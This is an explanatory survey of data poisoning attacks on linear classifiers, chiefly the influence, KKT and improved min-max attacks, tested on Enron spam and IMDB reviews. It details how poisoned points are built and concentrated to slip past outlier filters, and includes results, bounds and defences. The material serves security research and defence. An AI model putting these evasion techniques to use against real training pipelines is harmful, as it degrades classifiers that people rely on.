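Each round requires training a new SVM, solving one large system of equations for both points, and computing two projections. The basic version of the attack moves all 124 poisoned emails separately, so it needs 124 projections per round. It starts from randomly chosen clean emails with flipped labels. These different starting points often leave the poisoned emails far apart, where filters can find them. Using two locations solves that problem and saves time, but the attack still took hours on Enron, and IMDB was too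 large for it.

Gradient ascent can also stop at a poor local optimum. The earlier one-parameter model, with squared loss and one added point (x, −1), has

θ = (100 − x)/(100 + x²)

Suppose a filter keeps only points between −3 and 3. An attacker who starts with a point at x = 0.2 moves it right until it reaches the filter's limit at 3, where θ is 0.89. An attacker who starts at x = −0.2 moves the point left and stops at about −0.5, where θ is 1.0025 and any small move lowers the test loss. The first attack raises the test loss about 2,000 times as much as the second. In this model the attacker could try both starting points, but with thousands of features there are far too many starting points to try.

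The influence attack has no constraint for the loss filter either, because the trained model changes in every round, so Koh and colleagues rely on concentration instead. This worked in their experiments, but they acknowledge that its success depends partly on luck.

### Choosing a bad model first

The other two attacks start from decoy parameters, θ_decoy. These describe a model that has high test error but that the defender might still learn from slightly poisoned data.

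Most bad models are unsuitable. Training picks the model with the lowest total loss, so the decoy has to do at least as well on the poisoned training set as the clean model θ_c. Leaving regularisation aside, this means that

L_c(θ_decoy) − L_c(θ_c) ≤ ε [L_p(θ_c) − L_p(θ_decoy)]

The left-hand side is the decoy's extra loss on the clean data, and the right-hand side is its advantage on the poisoned points. With ε = 0.03, the advantage is small unless the clean model fits the poisoned points very badly and the decoy fits them well.

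For example, suppose the data has two features and two groups of points. The large group, 88% of the clean data, lies at (1, 0) with the label +1 and at (−1, 0) with the label −1. The small group, the other 12%, lies at (0, 1) with the label +1 and at (0, −1) with the label −1. The model's first weight classifies the large group and its second weight classifies the small one. The clean model is θ_c = (1, 1), which has zero loss. An attacker can add 3% poisoned points anywhere within a distance of 5 from the origin.

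The decoy (−0.2, −0.2) misclassifies everything and has a clean loss of 1.2. No allowed point has a loss above 8.1 under the clean model, so the decoy's advantage on the poisoned points is at most 0.03 × 8.1, or 0.24, which is too small for training ever to produce it. The decoy (1, −0.2) misclassifies only the small group and has a clean loss of 0.144. A point at (0, −5) with the label +1 has a loss of 6 under the clean model and zero under this decoy. That gives the decoy an advantage of 0.03 × 6, or 0.18, which is enough to outweigh its clean loss.

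In real data, with thousands of features, the attacker needs an automatic way to find decoys. Koh and colleagues use label flips:

1. Train θ_c on the clean data.
2. Take the test examples on which θ_c has a loss of at least γ, and flip their labels.
3. Add r copies of each flipped example to the clean data.
4. Train a model on the result. Its parameters are θ_decoy.

A model that fits a flipped test example gets the original wrong, so the decoy is likely to have a high test error. The attacker uses the flipped examples only to compute the decoy and never sends them to the defender, so their number can exceed the poisoning budget.

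An inequality explains why the decoy's clean loss stays low. Let R(θ; D) be the training objective on a data set D, including the penalty on large weights. Let α be the number of flipped examples, counting copies, divided by the number of clean ones. Since θ_decoy minimises the objective on the two sets together,

R(θ_decoy; D_c) + α R(θ_decoy; D_flip) ≤ R(θ_c; D_c) + α R(θ_c; D_flip)

R is never negative, so the second term on the left can only make that side larger. Dropping it gives

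R(θ_decoy; D_c) ≤ R(θ_c; D_c) + α R(θ_c; D_flip)

The first term on the right is the lowest value that any model can reach on the clean data. The decoy exceeds it by at most the last term, which is small if there are few flipped examples and the clean model fits them well. This is the reason for choosing test examples that the clean model fits badly before the flip. An email with a margin of −0.5 has a hinge loss of 1.5, which falls to 0.5 when its label changes. For an email with a margin of 2, the loss rises from 0 to 3. Adding 100 flipped emails of the first kind to the Enron data allows the average clean hinge loss to rise by about 0.012, while 100 of the second kind allow 0.073. (In an appendix, Koh and colleagues describe γ as a minimum on the loss after the flip. That would select the opposite examples and does not fit this argument.)

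However, an email that the clean model already misclassifies adds no new error, so to raise the test error the attacker also has to flip some emails that the clean model gets right. Those with margins just above zero are the easiest to flip. Lowering γ brings in more of them, and raising r makes the decoy fit them more closely. Both changes tend to raise the decoy's test error, but they also raise its clean loss, which makes the decoy harder to reach.

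The attacker cannot easily tell in advance which balance is best, so Koh and colleagues generated many decoys. For Enron, they combined nine values of r, from 1 to 33, with eleven values of γ, which gave 99 candidates. They dropped any candidate that had a lower test error and a higher training loss than another, leaving 48. For IMDB, which is slower to attack, they kept 18. They then computed an attack for each decoy and chose the attack that caused the highest test loss. The best attack did not always reach its decoy, because aiming for a very bad model and falling short sometimes did more damage than exactly reaching a less harmful one.

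### The KKT attack

Once the decoy is fixed, the attacker no longer has to work out what the defender will learn. The defender learns θ_decoy if the slope of the training objective is zero there, which gives the single equation

G + (1/n) × (sum of the slopes of the poisoned losses at θ_decoy) = 0

where

G = ∇L_c(θ_decoy) + (1 + ε)λθ_decoy

G combines the gradients of the clean data and the regulariser, and the attacker computes it once for each decoy. The gradients of the poisoned points must cancel G. The factor 1 + ε appears because the equation divides by the number of clean points instead of the total number of points. The equation is the first-order KKT condition for the training problem, which gives the attack its name.

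For an SVM, let ε₊ and ε₋ be the shares of poison with each label, so that ε₊ + ε₋ = ε. A positive point on the sloping part of the hinge loss has the gradient −x₊, and a negative one has the gradient x₋. The attacker therefore solves

minimise ‖G − ε₊x₊ + ε₋x₋‖ over x₊ and x₋

subject to θ_decoy·x₊ ≤ 1 and −θ_decoy·x₋ ≤ 1, with (x₊, +1) and (x₋, −1) both in F.

The two margin constraints keep the points on the sloping part of the loss. (The 2018 preprint has a misprint in the second constraint, which should refer to the negative point.)

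The decoy also helps the attacker get past the loss filter. If the attack works, the defender's model will be close to θ_decoy, so the attacker can require each poisoned point to have a loss below a threshold τ_y under the decoy. The KKT attack sets this threshold from the distribution of losses under the decoy. For the hinge loss, the margin of each poisoned point must then lie between 1 − τ_y and 1.

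With the shares fixed, the problem is convex, so a standard solver can find the best two points without stopping at a local optimum. Choosing the shares and the points together would introduce products of unknowns, such as ε₊x₊, and make the problem non-convex. Koh and colleagues therefore tried seven fixed splits for each decoy, from all the poison in the positive class to all of it in the negative class, which made 336 convex problems for the 48 Enron decoys. None of these requires training a model or inverting a Hessian, and the attack took seconds to do what took the influence attack hours.

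The equation also provides a quick check on whether a decoy is within reach. Suppose ε = 0.03 and no feasible point has a length above 10. Then

‖ε₊x₊ − ε₋x₋‖ ≤ ε₊‖x₊‖ + ε₋‖x₋‖ ≤ 0.03 × 10 = 0.3

The poison can cancel G only if G's length is at most 0.3, so the attacker cannot exactly reach a decoy with a longer G.

Passing this check is not enough, because the points must also have margins of at most 1 under the decoy. Taking the inner product of both sides of G = ε₊x₊ − ε₋x₋ with θ_decoy gives the shares multiplied by the two margins, so

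G·θ_decoy ≤ ε₊ + ε₋ = 0.03

This limit applies however long the poisoned points are. A long point pulls strongly on the model, but only until the model fits it.

In the example with two groups, the clean data pulls the second weight up with a strength of 0.12 whenever that weight is below 1. Poisoned points at (0, −5), labelled +1, pull it down with a strength of 0.03 × 5, or 0.15. The weight therefore falls to −0.2, where these points reach a margin of 1. The large group holds the first weight at 1, so the defender learns exactly the decoy (1, −0.2) and misclassifies 12% of the data. Turning the first weight negative would take a pull of 0.88, nearly six times the attacker's 0.15.

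When the gradients do not cancel completely, the defender learns a model that differs from the decoy, but regularisation limits the difference. If r is the length of the remaining gradient, the learned parameters lie within r/((1 + ε)λ) of the decoy. With the Enron value λ = 0.09, a remainder of 0.01 allows a distance of up to 0.11. This may barely change the test error but can still affect the loss filter. A change of 0.11 in the parameters can lower the margin of a point of length 10 by up to 1.1, and so raise its loss from almost nothing to above 1. To be safe, an attacker has to set a stricter loss threshold than the filter requires.

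The KKT attack also depends on a good decoy, as *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) points out. Koh and colleagues expect that their label-flip method might fail to find one against more sophisticated defences. Even with a suitable decoy, the attack may use more poison than necessary. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020) computes a lower bound on the number of points needed to produce a given model, and on MNIST-1-7 the KKT attack used far more. The bound may be too low, though, since the paper's own attack also far exceeded it. Gradient Canceling, a later refinement from *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, can reach a target model efficiently once the poisoning fraction exceeds a threshold.

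### The improved min-max attack

The basic min-max attack repeatedly adds the feasible point that the current model fits worst, and at small poisoning fractions a loss filter can catch these points. To prevent this, Koh and colleagues added one constraint, that every poisoned point must have a low loss under the decoy:

ℓ(θ_decoy; x, y) ≤ τ

They used τ = 0.25 in all their experiments, which for the hinge loss means a margin of at least 0.75 under the decoy. For each label y, the search for the next point becomes

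minimise y θ·x subject to y θ_decoy·x ≥ 0.75 and (x, y) in F.

The attacker solves this once for each label and adds the point with the higher loss. The new constraint is linear, so it doesn't make the search a harder type of problem.

Each chosen point moves the model towards the decoy. The poisoned part of an update adds a small multiple of yx to the weights, and

(θ_decoy − θ)·(yx) = margin under the decoy − margin under the current model

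The first margin is at least 0.75, and the algorithm searches for the point with the lowest possible second margin. If that margin is −3, the difference is at least 3.75. Training on the clean data pushes the model away from the decoy, but the decoy's low clean loss is meant to keep that push weak. If the model ends up near the decoy, it also fits the poisoned points well, so their loss is too low for the loss filter to discard them.

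In the example with two groups, the basic attack uses the positive point within 5 of the origin that has the highest loss under the clean model (1, 1). This point is (−3.54, −3.54), with a loss of 8.1. At 3% poisoning, copies of it pull on each weight with a strength of 0.106, which is too weak against either group. The model therefore stays at (1, 1) and classifies every clean point correctly, while the poisoned points still have a loss of 8.1. Part of the attack's strength is wasted on the first weight, which it cannot move.

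With the decoy (1, −0.2), the constraint rules this point out because its margin under the decoy is −2.8. The worst remaining positive point is (−0.25, −4.99). Its loss under the clean model is only 6.2, but it pulls almost entirely on the second weight, with a strength of 0.15 against the small group's 0.12. Training on 3% copies of it gives the model (1, −0.25), which misclassifies the small group. The poisoned points now have zero loss and the small group has a loss of 1.25, so any points the loss filter discards are clean.

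The constraint does not help if the decoy is out of reach. With the decoy (−0.2, −0.2), the point (−3.54, −3.54) satisfies the constraint, so the algorithm chooses the same point as the basic attack and fails in the same way. The attacker therefore has to try many decoys here too. The constraint also limits the algorithm's upper bound to attacks whose points have a low loss under that decoy, so a defender cannot use the bound as a certificate against all attacks.

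Koh and colleagues found that the points chosen by the basic algorithm were already quite concentrated. For word counts, they added the rounding constraint and included two or three copies of each email, as described earlier. A min-max attack on Enron with 62 different emails, each included twice, requires solving at least 124 convex problems for each decoy, compared with seven for the KKT attack. The min-max attack is therefore slower than the KKT attack, but still much faster than the influence attack.

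The min-max attack, however, handles several classes more easily because it chooses a label at every step, so the attacker does not have to decide in advance how to split the poison between classes. With the other two attacks, the attacker would have to search over the shares of poison at up to 90 locations for the ten digits of MNIST. Even two possible shares for each location would give 2⁹⁰ combinations, about 10²⁷. The min-max attack also works with non-convex feasible sets if the attacker can still find the worst point.

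However, it suits only indiscriminate attacks because, like the basic version, it assumes that the test data resembles the clean training data. An attacker who wants errors on one sender's emails can use the influence or KKT attack unchanged, by putting only that sender's emails in the test set.

| | Influence | KKT | Improved min-max |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | Gradients through training, and a class split chosen in advance | Decoys, a convex problem for each class split, and a search over splits | Decoys, and a way to find the worst feasible point |
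| Filters passed by constraint | L2, slab | L2, slab, loss | L2, slab, loss |
| Filters passed by concentration | k-NN, SVD, loss | k-NN, SVD | k-NN, SVD |
| Targeted attacks | Yes | Yes | No |
| More than two classes | Impractical with many classes | Impractical with many classes | Yes |
| Main weak point | Slow, and can stop at a poor local optimum | Depends on a good decoy and on convexity | Depends on a good decoy, and slower than KKT |

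## 2018 to 2022: effects on a spam filter and a sentiment classifier

Koh and colleagues tested their three attacks mainly on the Enron emails and the IMDB reviews. They first reported the results in 2018 and published a revised version with further experiments in 2022. The attacker added 3% poisoned points, and the defender discarded 5% of each class before training a linear SVM.

For each attack, they computed one set of poisoned points meant to pass all five filters, then tested it against each filter separately. They judged the attack by the lowest of the five test errors, because an attacker may not know which filter the defender will choose. The defender fitted every filter to the full mixture of clean and poisoned data, so the measured errors already reflect any weakening of the attack by the attacker's approximations.

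### Test errors and running times

| Attack | Enron test error | IMDB test error | Time on Enron |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 11.9% | |
| Influence | 18.3% | Too slow to run | 286 minutes to reach 17% |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27.8% | 27 seconds to reach 17% |
| Improved min-max | 23.7% | 29.2% | 28 minutes for the first decoy, which gave 23.0% |

About 30% of the Enron emails are spam, so a filter that let every email through would have an error of about 30%. After the min-max attack, the trained classifier's error was only slightly lower. The error rose by about seven percentage points for each percentage point of poison on Enron, and by nearly six on IMDB. The earlier attack by Steinhardt and colleagues had reached 23% error on IMDB with the same amount of poison, and its poisoned points had to pass only the L2 and slab filters.

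The gap between the KKT and min-max attacks is too small to rank them. It amounts to about 12 of the 1,035 Enron test emails, and the random rounding of word counts makes the results vary from run to run.

Smaller attacks also worked. A version of the influence attack that refits the filters as it goes raised the error on the Enron data to 13% with 1% poisoned data (41 emails), and to more than 20% with 3%. The 1% attack therefore increased the error roughly half as much as the 3% attack.

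With only the L2 filter in place, the KKT attack was more than 600 times as fast as the influence attack at reaching 17%, even though the KKT attack ran on two ordinary processor cores and the influence attack also had a graphics processor. Speed determines which data sets an attacker can feasibly poison.

### What each filter contributed

Every attack was designed to pass all five filters, so Koh and colleagues could ask how much weaker the defence would be without each filter.

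The L2 filter was essential, because without its limit on distance an attacker can change the model arbitrarily.

The slab filter lowered the error by a few percentage points on every data set tested. This made the most difference on the two image sets, where errors were low to begin with. With 1% poisoned data, the influence attack raised the error on Dogfish to 5%, but it would have reached 8% without the filter. On MNIST-1-7, the error stayed close to its clean value of 0.7% with the filter and would have reached 4% without it.

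On Enron, the loss filter also reduced the error by a few percentage points, mainly by removing emails whose loss had risen when their word counts were rounded.

The k-NN and SVD filters did almost nothing to reduce the damage from the attacks, but this holds only for attackers who place their points close together. The SVD filter was one of the two most effective filters against an earlier version of the influence attack that scattered its points, so dropping it would make such attacks easier again.

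No test combined the five filters. A defender could discard every point that any of them flags, which would remove up to 25% of each class. Most of the poisoned points would probably survive, since the attacker designs them to pass every filter, but any that fail even one filter because of rounding would be removed.

### Attacks with parts removed

Koh and colleagues tested which of their ideas mattered by removing them one at a time. Without the constraint that allows for rounding, the influence attack caused a few percentage points less error on Enron. When they also let the attack change each of the 124 poisoned emails separately, instead of using copies of two, the loss and SVD filters removed many of the emails and kept the error to 11% or less.

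In the 2018 version of this test, the weaker attack also lacked the smoothed hinge loss, and it stayed below about 10%. The 2022 version used the smoothed loss for both attacks and the result hardly changed, so most of the difference seems to come from concentrating the points.

Decoy parameters mattered about as much to the min-max attack. Without them, the attack raised the Enron error to only 10.0% against the loss filter, compared with 23.7% for the full attack. The original version of the older attack, without the improved rounding and repeated emails, was even less effective.

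Even these weaker attacks more than tripled the classifier's error, which was 2.9% without poisoning. The sanitisation filters reduced the damage considerably but did not return the error to that level.

An attack that changed only labels did much less damage. Koh and colleagues adapted the alfa method, which selects points that the clean model fits badly and the poisoned model fits well. They let the attacker take emails from the test set, flip their labels and add them to the training data, which should favour the attacker. The defender used only the L2 filter. With 3% poisoned data, the error on Enron still rose by only two percentage points, while the three main attacks raised it by 15 to 21. An attacker apparently has to control the features as well as the labels to get past a filter and do serious damage.

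Refitting the filters during the attack helps the attacker mainly by weakening the slab filter. On Enron, that filter reduced the error the attack caused by only a few percentage points, so refitting made little difference with 3% poisoned data. Refitting mattered much more on MNIST-1-7 with 30% poisoned data, where the influence attack raised the error by 1.1 percentage points without refitting and by 7.5 with it.

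Steinhardt and colleagues had raised the error by 39 points in the same setting, using a semidefinite program designed to move the averages. Koh and colleagues suggest that they may have chosen a poor step size or starting point, or that gradient methods may work badly for such large attacks.

### When the attacker cannot see the test set

The attacker in the main experiments knows the test emails, but a real attacker who wants errors on future mail has no such list.

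Koh and colleagues therefore repeated the Enron attacks using the clean training data instead of the test data. The error was now 10.9% under the influence attack, 16.5% under the KKT attack and 19.0% under the min-max attack. The increase over the clean error was about half as large as with the test data for the influence attack, about 70% as large for the KKT attack and more than three quarters as large for the min-max attack.

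The influence attack probably lost the most because it adjusts every feature of its points to suit particular test emails, and some of that adjustment doesn't help with new ones. The other two attacks use the test set mainly to choose decoys. An attacker with a separate sample of similar emails would probably do better than these figures, though not quite as well as one who knows the test set itself.

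Nobody tested the opposite case, in which the attacker knows the test data but not the clean training data. Koh and colleagues expect that a similar data set would work almost as well in its place if the training set is large, because their attacks depend on the clean data mainly through its average gradient.

### When the defender trains a different model

The attacks also assume that the defender minimises the hinge loss exactly. In one test, the defender instead made a single pass through the data with stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the model a little after each example. In another, the defender replaced the hinge loss with the logistic loss.

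All three attacks remained effective against four of the filters, but the loss filter now removed much of the damage. Its scores depend on the defender's own model, so a point with a low loss under the model the attacker expects can have a high loss under a slightly different one. The other four filters use only the positions of the points, or their positions and labels, so they discard the same points whatever model the defender trains afterwards.

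This is an advantage for the loss filter, but defenders should not rely on it. Koh and colleagues recommend that attackers who are unsure of the defender's model set a stricter limit on the loss under the decoy, though they did not measure how much damage such an attack would do.

### Why more regularisation often helped the attacker

Koh and colleagues found that regularisation often made poisoning more damaging, even though it limits the influence of any single training example. They designed the Enron attacks for a regularisation strength of λ = 0.09, the value that worked best on clean data, and let the defender use values from 0.009 to 0.9.

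The test error generally rose with λ when the L2 filter was used. The filter discards the same emails at every value of λ, so the increase must come from the training. At λ = 0.009, the influence attack caused an error below 10%, but the min-max attack still caused an error of 22%.

Their explanation is that a strongly regularised model has too little freedom to fit both the clean data and the poison. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that 12% of all emails are spam that the classifier can recognise only by the word "refinance", which each contains once. The attacker adds 3% poisoned emails, marked as legitimate, which contain "refinance" five times and one word that no other email uses. The remaining clean emails contain neither word. Minimising the regularised hinge loss gives these results:

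| λ | Weight of "refinance" | Weight of the unused word | "Refinance" spam | Loss of each poisoned email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.009 | 0.31 | −2.53 | Recognised | 0 |
| 0.09 | −0.14 | −0.29 | Missed | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.03 | −0.03 | Missed | 0.81 |

With weak regularisation, the model can treat the poisoned emails as an exception by giving the unused word a large negative weight and keeping a positive weight on "refinance", so it classifies both groups correctly. At λ = 0.09, the penalty on such a large weight is too high. The model instead fits the poisoned emails by making the weight of "refinance" negative, and it then misses all of that spam. Without the poisoned emails, it would recognise the spam at all three values of λ.

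The last row also shows a benefit of regularisation. At λ = 0.9 the model no longer fits the poisoned emails well, so their loss rises. In the Enron experiments, increasing λ could likewise make the loss filter more effective, because some emails that had passed it at λ = 0.09 now had too high a loss to pass.

The min-max attack was an exception. As λ rose from 0.09, it at first did more damage, even against the loss filter. Koh and colleagues suspect that its strict limit on the loss under the decoy left enough margin for the change in the model. The KKT attack sets a looser limit, and the influence attack sets none.

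These results also suggest that the attacks do not depend on overfitting. If they did, more regularisation should have weakened them.

However, part of the rise in error at high λ may not come from poisoning, since too much regularisation also harms a model trained on clean data. The attacker also used the same poisoned emails for every value of λ. An attacker who expected λ = 0.009 could design new emails for it, so the low error under the influence attack at that value does not mean that a defender would be safe there.

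### The opposite result without filters

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They studied gradient-based poisoning and attacks on already trained models, using handwritten digits, Android apps and photographs of faces. They related a model's vulnerability to its input gradients, which measure how quickly the loss changes when the input changes. In a linear classifier, these gradients grow with the size of the weights. Regularisation keeps the weights small, and in their experiments poisoning did more damage to less regularised models.

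Koh and colleagues point to two differences that may explain the disagreement. The defender in the other study used no filter, so a poisoned image could be extreme as long as it was a valid image. The training sets were also small relative to the number of features, with 500 images of 784 pixels in one digit experiment. Under those conditions, a weakly regularised model can change a lot to fit a few unusual points. On Enron, the L2 filter had already removed the most extreme points, and the remaining danger came from the combined effect of many moderate points that shifted the model in the same direction. Neither group varied the filter, the size of the data set and λ together, so it is unclear which difference matters more.

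The two studies also lead to different advice for an attacker who does not know the defender's settings. Koh and colleagues recommend preparing for weak regularisation, because attacks designed for strong regularisation may fail if the defender uses less. Demontis and colleagues found that simpler models, which include strongly regularised ones, are usually better stand-ins for an unknown target. The loss of a simpler model varies more smoothly, so a gradient search is less likely to stop at a point that works only against the stand-in.

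Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023) later questioned the use of a fixed λ in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*. They let the defender choose λ by measuring the loss on a small set of trusted data. The attacker knew about this procedure and designed the poison to defeat it. In tests on image data with logistic regression and neural networks, the chosen λ rose with the amount of poison, and the stronger regularisation reduced the damage. They concluded that experiments with a fixed λ overstate how vulnerable models are.

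Carnerero-Cano and colleagues say that their results are not directly comparable with those on Enron, because the threat models differ. Their defender has trusted data, for example, which the Enron defender lacks. The practical lesson is therefore limited to saying that regularisation can help a defender who has clean data to tune it on, but that increasing it behind a filter without such data may make matters worse.

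### Weaker effects on images

The attacks did less damage to image classifiers. With 3% poisoned data, the influence attack raised the error on Dogfish from 1.3% to about 8% and had no appreciable effect on MNIST-1-7. This agrees with the certificates that Steinhardt and colleagues had computed, which put a low upper bound on the damage for both data sets when the attack is small.

The full MNIST set, with all ten digits, was easier to attack than the 1s and 7s alone. Koh and colleagues used only the min-max attack on it, since the other two are impractical with so many classes. Adding 3% poisoned data, or 1,800 images, raised the error from 7.5% to 15.2% against the L2 filter and to 13.7% against the loss filter. The increase against the loss filter, about six percentage points, was less than a third of that on Enron.

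### Linear models and unreadable emails

All of these results are for linear classifiers, whose training has a single best solution that the attacker can predict. A neural network can end up with different parameters depending on the random numbers used in training, so poison that works in one run might fail in the next. But an attacker might also be able to steer the training towards a poor solution. Koh and colleagues left open whether their attacks would work on such models.

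The attacker in every experiment also saw the clean training data. Experiments that hid the test set or changed the defender's training each removed only one of the attacker's advantages. For example, the attacker who caused an error of 19.0% without seeing the test set still knew the defender's loss function and λ. A real attacker would probably do less damage than in the main results, but it is hard to say how much less.

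The poisoned emails are also only lists of word counts, which may not form readable text, and a person might disagree with their labels. Koh and colleagues accept this because they focus on systems that receive too much data for people to inspect. They contrast their attacks with clean-label attacks, whose examples look correctly labelled to a human expert but may still be statistical outliers. An attacker facing both human reviewers and automatic filters would need emails that pass both. None of these experiments measured how much damage such emails could do.

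## 2021 to 2026: what makes a data set easy or hard to poison

With 3% poisoned data, Koh and colleagues raised the error on Enron by more than 20 percentage points but had almost no effect on MNIST-1-7. Either their attacks were too weak for MNIST-1-7, or something about the data limits any attack. To find out, Suya, Zhang and colleagues ran four attacks on linear classifiers without any filter in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023). The attacks mostly did similar damage to any one data set, but the damage varied widely between data sets. With 3% poison, the best attack raised an SVM's error by 2.4 points on MNIST-1-7 and by 31.9 on Enron.

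This suggests that the data matters more than the choice of attack, although all four attacks could share a weakness. On Enron, several of them did less damage when they used more poison, so those attacks were not optimal. An optimal attack never does less damage with more poison, because the attacker can use the extra poison to copy points already in the training set, in the same proportions, which leaves the trained model unchanged.

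### An attack that adds one point at a time

Three of the four attacks were the influence, KKT and min-max attacks. The other comes from *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, which has the same first author. Like the KKT attack, it starts from decoy parameters, but the attacker does not have to fix the number of poisoned points in advance. The attack repeats three steps:

1. Train a model θ_t on the clean data and the poison added so far.
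2. Find the permitted point with the largest value of ℓ(θ_t; x, y) − ℓ(θ_decoy; x, y).
3. Add that point, and stop once the largest difference is small enough.

In the earlier example with two groups, the decoy (1, −0.2) misclassifies the small group. If this group has 120 of the 1,000 clean points, the attack adds copies of the point (0, −5) with the label +1, which has a loss of 6 under the clean model and zero under the decoy. Each copy pulls the second weight down with a strength of 5, while the small group pulls it up with a total strength of 120. The first 23 copies change nothing, the 24th produces a tie, and the 25th moves the weight from 1 to −0.2, its value in the decoy.

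For convex losses, the paper proves that the attack approaches any decoy that training on some data set could produce. After T poisoned points, the best model so far satisfies

largest remaining loss difference ≤ (regret + extra clean loss of the decoy) / (γT)

where γ is a positive constant that depends on the decoy. The extra clean loss is the decoy's total training loss on the clean data, including the penalty on large weights, minus that of the clean model. For an SVM, the regret grows no faster than the logarithm of T, so the bound shrinks towards zero.

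The formula also favours decoys with low clean loss. The researchers found such decoys by changing Koh and colleagues' label-flip method so that it updates the model used to select the examples. On MNIST-1-7, approaching a decoy with 11% test error then took 2,432 poison points, less than half as many as before.

### A lower bound on the poison needed

The earlier condition for a reachable decoy compared its total loss with that of the clean model. The same comparison with any other model θ gives a lower bound on the number of poisoned points:

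n [L_c(θ_decoy) − L_c(θ)] / max over (x, y) in F of [ℓ(θ; x, y) − ℓ(θ_decoy; x, y)]

The denominator is the largest amount of the decoy's extra clean loss that one poisoned point can offset. In the example, comparing the decoy with the clean model gives 1,000 × 0.144 / 6 = 24, the number of poisoned points that produced the tie. A stricter filter raises the bound. If it kept only points within 4 of the origin, the denominator would fall to 4.8 and the attacker would need 30 poisoned points.

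In practice, the researchers computed the bound for each model that arose during the attack and kept the highest value. The table shows their results for SVMs, with percentages of the clean training data in brackets.

| Data set | Test error reached | Poisoned points used | Lower bound for that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 5.4% | 1,737 (13%) | 874 (6.7%) |
| MNIST-1-7 | 9.8% | 5,458 (42%) | 3,850 (30%) |
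| MNIST-1-7 | 14.1% | 6,192 (48%) | 4,904 (38%) |
| Dogfish | 10.2% | 32 (1.8%) | 15 (0.8%) |
| Dogfish | 18.0% | 89 (4.9%) | 45 (2.5%) |
| Dogfish | 28.3% | 169 (9.4%) | 83 (4.6%) |

MNIST-1-7 needed far more poison than Dogfish, and the lower bounds show that choosing the points better could not have eliminated this difference for these particular models. The bounds do not give the least poison needed for a given error rate, because another model with the same error may take less poison to produce. The improved decoy with 11% error took 2,432 points, well below the bound of 3,850 for the model with 9.8% error.

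Against SVMs, the new attack and the KKT attack raised the overall error by similar amounts, although the KKT attack raised it further with 6,192 points on MNIST-1-7, to 17.3%. For logistic regression, the KKT attack's optimisation problem is not convex, and with 3,907 points the attack raised the error to only 2.9%, compared with 12.9% for the new attack.

The gap was widest when the attacker wanted errors on one group of people in Adult, a data set for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000. In one test with logistic regression, accuracy on the group was 95.8% after the KKT attack and 0.5% after the new one. The researchers tested neither attack against a filter.

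### Thresholds for reaching a model

In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu derive a threshold that requires no training to compute. For an SVM without regularisation, it is the same as the earlier limit on the KKT attack, which came from the inner product of the gradients with the decoy's weights. For logistic regression, a poisoned point with margin t contributes −t/(1 + eᵗ) to that inner product, which is never below −0.278. The two thresholds are

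τ = θ_decoy·∇L_c(θ_decoy) for an SVM

τ = θ_decoy·∇L_c(θ_decoy) / 0.278 for logistic regression

If the poisoning fraction is below τ, no set of poisoned points can produce the decoy exactly. Above τ, some set can if the attacker can place points anywhere. Linear regression with squared loss has no such threshold, because a single point's contribution has no limit.

In the example with two groups, the decoy (1, −0.2) has a threshold of 0.2 × 0.12, or 2.4%, which agrees with the lower bound. But the decoy (1, −0.05) makes the same mistakes and has a threshold of only 0.6%. To reach it with that little poison, the attacker has to place the poisoned points at (0, −20). A filter that keeps only points within 5 of the origin rules this out, so the attacker again needs at least 2.4%. A high threshold for one bad model therefore gives little protection unless something also limits where the poison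 can go.

Lu, Kamath and Yu tested the threshold with their Gradient Canceling attack. On a small two-dimensional data set, they aimed for models that misclassified every point, and the attack succeeded only when the poisoning fraction reached the threshold. In higher dimensions, the results matched the threshold less closely, which they attribute mainly to the harder optimisation.

### Separation, spread and room for poison

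Thresholds and lower bounds apply to one chosen model at a time. Suya and colleagues looked for properties of the data that would predict the damage without choosing a bad model first. They project every point onto the weights θ of the clean model and measure three quantities:

- Sep, the distance between the two class averages of θ·x
- SD, the standard deviation of θ·x within the classes
- Size, the largest value of θ·x among all permitted points minus the smallest

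For an SVM, they prove that the best attack's test error is at most

L_c(θ_c) + ε(1 + Size)

where L_c here is the average loss over the whole clean distribution. The first term tends to be small when the classes are far apart compared with their spread. The second is the most that the poison can add to the loss of the clean model. The proof uses the same idea as the 2017 certificate.

They also worked out the best attack exactly for a one-dimensional case in which both classes follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation. Training sets the position of the classifier's boundary and its weight, which must be 1 or −1 and determines which side is positive. The attacker can place poison anywhere between −u and u, but the best attack uses only the two ends, with points at −u labelled +1 and points at u labelled −1.

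For example, suppose the classes have averages of −1 and 1 and a standard deviation of 1. On the clean data, the clean model has an average hinge loss of 0.40 and a model that swaps the two sides has a loss of 2.01, a gap of 1.61. Each poisoned point has a loss of 1 + u under the clean model and zero under the swapped one. With 3% poison divided equally between the two ends, the swapped model has the lower total loss once 0.03(1 + u) exceeds 1.61, at about u = 53. If the averages are −3 and 3, the gap rises to 3.99 and u has to reach about 132.

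| Class averages | Clean error | u = 50 | u = 100 | u = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| −3 and 3 | 0.13% | 0.32% | 0.32% | 99.87% |

Separation between the classes protects the classifier only while the range permitted for poisoned points is too small for the attacker to swap the two classes' predicted labels. The attacker can then only shift the decision boundary, which does little harm when the classes are well separated. If the range is large enough for a swap, good separation makes the damage worse, because almost every correct prediction becomes wrong.

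The table shows sudden jumps because the size of the weight was fixed. In simulations where the weight could vary, the error rose gradually with u, and rose more for classes with a larger spread. Distant poison points made the weight smaller, so more clean points had small margins.

### The pattern across data sets

The next table gives the results for SVMs with 3% poison and no filter. Two of the data sets are other pairs of MNIST digits, and the last is Enron without the 3% of emails nearest the clean model's boundary. Suya and colleagues computed both ratios on the test points that the clean model classified correctly.

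| Data set | Clean error | Increase in error (points) | Sep/SD | Sep/Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST-6-9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
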